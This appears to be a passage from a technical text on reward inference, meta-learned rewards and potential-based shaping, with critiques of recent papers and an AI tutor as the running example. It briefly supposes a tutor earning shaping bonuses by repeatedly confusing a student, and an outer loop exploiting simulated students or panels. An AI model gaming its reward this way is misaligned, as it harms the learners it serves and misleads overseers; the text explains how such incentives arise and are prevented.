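When actions vary continuously, as in steering, a model of a person can be almost exactly right in every situation and still, in the worst case, lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. The distance between the true and inferred parameters can exceed 70% of the largest distance possible. Hong and colleagues prove this by imagining a person who is slightly more likely than the model predicts to take exactly the recorded actions. This barely changes the person's overall behaviour, but the program fits the reward only to the recorded actions.

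Hong and colleagues consider this case contrived, and they prove a more encouraging result for better-behaved models:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat v-v\rVert^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\right]$$

Here v and v̂ are the true and inferred reward parameters, and D_KL measures how far the assumed behaviour π̃ is from the person's real behaviour π\*, averaged over the situations the person meets. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. The constant c is larger when choices depend more sharply on the reward.

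The condition behind this result is roughly that if an action becomes less attractive as a person cares more about something, it can't become attractive again as they care even more. That often seems reasonable, but a tutor could meet exceptions. A student who cares little about understanding might ask for full solutions to copy, one who cares more might avoid them, and one who cares a great deal might ask for them to study every step.

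In experiments with simple grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, some of which used data from real people, small errors in the model of the person did not produce large errors in the inferred reward. This is good evidence against the view that reward inference needs a perfect model of human psychology. However, Hong and colleagues assume that, with a correct model of the person, the data would identify a unique reward. Their result also concerns how accurately a program recovers the reward behind someone's behaviour, not whether that person would endorse the behaviour.

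A reward model trained on comparisons can reward means as if they were ends and average the preferences of groups it can't distinguish. Another approach is to judge a reward by the behaviour it produces.

### Two loops

A meta-learned reward has adjustable parameters η. In an inner loop, a learner tries to maximise the reward r_η. In an outer loop, a second process scores the resulting behaviour on a separate measure F and adjusts η to raise that score. The aim is to find

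$$\eta^*=\arg\max_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[F(h_\eta)\right]$$

where h_η is the history of everything that happens while the learner trains on r_η.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) takes the idea from evolution. It treats F as evolutionary fitness and defines the best reward as the one that leads a particular kind of learner to the highest average fitness across a range of environments.

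They tested this with a simulated creature on a 6 × 6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The creature gains a point of fitness for each step it isn't hungry. Water adds no fitness, but the creature can't eat while it is thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was as follows.

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
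|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

While the creature was hungry, relieving its thirst raised the reward by 0.04 per step. This reward led to much higher fitness than any reward based on hunger alone, so a learner can do better when its reward includes something that matters only as a means to fitness. Some rewards penalized thirst too heavily, which kept the creature free of thirst far more of the time but produced less fitness. The outer loop rejected them because it scored each reward by the creature's fitness, not by how much reward the creature collected.

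### From trying every reward to following a gradient

Trying thousands of rewards is possible on a small grid but not with a neural network. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, calculate how a small change in the reward would alter the learner's next update, and how that update would alter its score. They call the score that defines the task the extrinsic reward and the learned addition the intrinsic reward. If θ stands for the policy's parameters, each round has two updates:

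$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta J^{\mathrm{ex+in}}(\theta)\qquad\qquad \eta'=\eta+\beta\,\nabla_{\theta'}J^{\mathrm{ex}}(\theta')\,\nabla_\eta\theta'$$

J^(ex+in) is the expected return from both rewards together, J^ex is the return from the extrinsic reward alone, and α and β are the step sizes. The policy learns from both rewards, but only the extrinsic reward determines how the intrinsic reward changes.

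Adding a learned reward improved the results on all 15 Atari games, by more than 10% on nine of them. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Zheng and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each game but kept the standard learner's default settings. In simulated robot control, they used the same settings throughout, and the learned reward helped in four of five tasks and hurt in the other.

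They motivate their work partly by the difficulty of combining energy use, throughput and delay in one reward. Their method doesn't address that difficulty, because the outer loop needs a score, such as the points in a game. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) describes a system by Jaderberg and colleagues that tunes its rewards by simulated evolution but also builds them from game points.

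Zheng, Oh and colleagues later extended the outer measure to a learner's whole lifetime in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019). In one task, the learner has 200 attempts to reach an invisible goal that stays in the same place. A useful reward should encourage the learner to explore until it finds the goal, then to return there. To make this possible, the learned reward takes the entire history of earlier attempts as input.

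For a tutor, an attempt could be a lesson and a lifetime could be a school year. An outer measure taken at the end of the year could then favour lesson rewards that lead the tutor to reduce its support, which EDUARDO's single-problem reward couldn't do. But this would take a lot of computation, since each lifetime can include thousands of policy updates. Zheng and colleagues calculate the effect of the reward over only a limited number of updates and use a second network to estimate the rest.

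They also found that a learned reward could be used to train new kinds of learner and still worked when the effects of actions changed, whereas copied policies transferred poorly. This could help tutoring companies that want to keep the same reward when they replace the underlying language model.

### Shaping that leaves the goal alone

Designers often add rewards for intermediate progress to make learning faster, a practice called shaping. Suppose an AI tutor gets a bonus of 1 whenever a student goes from being stuck to working again. It could earn 10 points by confusing the student ten times and getting her working again each time.

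Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to prevent this. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward at each step:

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

If being stuck has a potential of 0, working has a potential of 1 and γ is 1, each rescue still earns a point, but confusing the student costs one. Over a session of T steps, all the terms in the middle cancel:

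$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential at the end of a session to 0, shaping changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

For the same reason, this kind of shaping can't add a value that the original reward lacks. With equal weights on progress and independence, the earlier explaining, hands-off and mixed lesson policies earned 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. A starting potential of −0.2 raises each total by 0.2, to 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, so the mixed policy still earns the least. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several common algorithms, this shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is, which can speed up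 learning but doesn't change the goal.

If a tutor's reward depends on an independence test months later, shaping might still help it find a good policy that it would otherwise miss. *Reinforcement Teaching* (Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues, 2022) gives an automated teacher a reward of −1 for each step until its student reaches a target, plus any change in the student's performance. An action that raises performance from 40% to 55% adds 0.15 to the reward, and one that reverses the gain subtracts 0.15. This teacher learned faster than one without the extra term. However, its students were machine-learning programs, so the experiments don't show how well such a reward would work with people.

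Engineers often accept the risk of changing the goal. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that don't preserve the best policy.

### Meta-learned shaping for a language model

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published in July, proposes a method called MeRLa that learns a shaping term before training a language model. A small network reads numerical summaries of a prompt and an answer and produces a number, Φ. The full reward is

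$$\hat R(x,y)=R_{\text{base}}(x,y)+0.3\,\Phi(x,y)$$

where R_base comes from an ordinary reward model. The network learns from 64 auxiliary tasks with three aims: to score preferred answers above rejected ones, to spread the scores out, and to stay close to the potential-based form. Chu then freezes the network and trains the language model with a standard algorithm.

Chu compared MeRLa with supervised training and four other methods, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The table shows the two strongest alternatives.

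| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate) | MT-Bench (score) | MATH (accuracy) | IFEval (instructions followed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.3% | 8.58 | 44.5% | 74.8% |
| DAPO | 86.9% | 8.81 | 47.8% | 77.3% |
| GRPO with MeRLa | 90.8% | 9.14 | 53.4% | 81.2% |

These are large gains, but Chu's explanation of them doesn't match the published algorithm. Chu describes an inner loop that trains a model on each task, but the algorithm adjusts the shaping network using only pairs of answers. It never trains a policy and checks how that policy behaves, so it is more like training a second reward model than like the two loops that Singh and colleagues describe.

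The other problem is Chu's claim that the shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof relies on the added terms cancelling except at the start and the end, but here the end state is the finished answer, which the language model chooses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full solution has a base reward of 0.6 and a potential of 0, while a hint has a base reward of 0.5 and a potential of 1. If γ is 1 and the empty answer has a potential of 0, the full rewards are 0.6 for the solution and 0.8 for the hint, so the shaping reverses their ranking.

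If every finished answer had a potential of 0, the guarantee would hold, but the shaping term would be the same for every answer to a prompt. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the term would cancel out and not affect training. The gains in the table therefore suggest that the shaping changed what the model was trained to prefer.

In principle, such a term could add a value that the base reward lacks, but only if the preference pairs contain evidence of it. Chu also tried a base reward that added up scores for helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, reasoning and fluency with fixed weights. MeRLa raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 88.5% to 92.0%, but this increase doesn't show how MeRLa handled conflicts between those qualities. Chu did not test fairness between groups.

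### Personal rewards from a few examples

Meta-learning can also fit a reward to one person. In *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), each user's reward is a weighted sum of shared base functions:

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

The inner loop adjusts the weights w to fit a few of the user's choices. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights and the base functions φ so that this brief adjustment is enough to predict the user's other choices well.

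In an invented example, one base function scores a hint's brevity and the other scores its detail. The starting weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so a brief hint scores 0.6 and a detailed one 0.4. If a student picks the detailed hint, one adjustment with a step size of 0.5 changes the weights to about 0.33 and 0.67, so the model now predicts that she will prefer detail.

Cai and colleagues tested the method with two base functions on conversations from 1,287 people in the PRISM dataset and on summaries judged by 40 people. The table shows how often each reward model predicted which answer a user preferred.

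| Reward model | PRISM | Summaries (100 examples per user) |
|---|---|---|
| One model shared by everyone | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| LoRe (personal weights) | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| SynthesizeMe (written user profiles) | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| Meta-learned, older features | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Meta-learned, newer features | 65.3% | 69.6% |

None of the earlier personalized methods beat the shared model on PRISM, where each person supplied about six conversations. The meta-learned model beat it by less than a point. The shared model apparently used the older features, and when the meta-learned model used them too, its lead was only half a point. A few choices seem to provide little information about how one person differs from another.

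The outer loop also gives more weight to users whose choices are hard to predict, which makes it a softer version of the rule that favours the worst-off. Removing this weighting lowered accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users from 37.9% to 37.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Concentrating more narrowly on the hardest-to-predict tenth of users lowered overall accuracy and didn't help the worst-served users.

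An accuracy of 38% is worse than guessing, but it doesn't prove that these users have unusual values. If the model were right 65% of the time for everyone and each person had ten test questions, the tenth of people with the lowest scores would still average about 37% by chance. Researchers would need to test the same people again to find out whether the model is consistently less accurate for them.

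Cai and colleagues report nearly the same accuracy for new users, who supplied a few examples after training, as for people in the training data. But they split one pool of people at random to form the two groups, so the new users resembled the old ones. Even the shared model did equally well on both groups. The experiment doesn't show how accurate the model would be for a child learning English if the training data came from fluent adults.

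The formula suggests one way the model could fail such a child. Adjusting the weights only changes how much each existing base function counts. If the child prefers hints that explain difficult words, but no base function measures whether a hint does this, the model cannot learn the preference from any number of examples.

The outer loop also rewards only accuracy, so a model would score well for correctly predicting choices that the student wished she didn't make.

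### What the outer measure has to include

The main difficulty with meta-learning a reward is that someone still has to choose the outer measure. Suppose a designer takes the equally weighted reward for the three lesson policies and adds an adjustable bonus, b, for hints. Explaining and standing back each earn 0.5, and the mixed policy earns 0.4 + b, so the inner learner chooses the mixed policy once b is above 0.1.

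The outer loop keeps the bonus if the outer measure is the lower of a student's two scores, because that measure rises from 0 to 0.4 when b passes 0.1. It removes the bonus if the measure is the average of the two scores, which falls from 0.5 to 0.4 at the same point. Fairness also depends on the outer measure. With the two styles of hint described earlier, averaging over students leads to style 1, and weighting the groups equally leads to style 2.

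For higher-order values, even an end-of-year test of the student's independence wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't show whether the tutor respected her decision about how to learn.

Choosing the reward in an outer loop can still help. A designer would normally have to know the mixed policy in advance to write a reward for it by hand, but the outer loop in the example finds a suitable bonus without that knowledge. Singh and colleagues allow the outer measure to be any function of the whole history, so it could include a limit on giveaways or the outcome for the worst-off group, even if the inner reward is a simple sum.

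The outer measure can also be too slow or expensive to use as a reward in every lesson. A school could run a small outer loop by hand. It would train six tutors with different values of λ, give each to 400 students, and keep the one whose students did best on a test a month later. This would take 2,400 students, but testing 3,240 rewards, the number Singh and colleagues tested on their simulated creature, would take about 1.3 million. A large search would therefore need simulated students, and the outer loop could learn to exploit their flaws just as an ordinary tutor can.

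The outer measure could also come from people. For example, a panel of parents and teachers could watch the finished tutors at work and judge them. But a tutor that looks good in a short demonstration may do worse over a year, and searching through many tutors makes the panel more likely to choose one that merely looks good.

Parents would learn very little from the parameters of a learned reward, so a school that wanted to let them challenge a tutor's priorities would need to publish the outer measure and show how the tutor behaves when values conflict.
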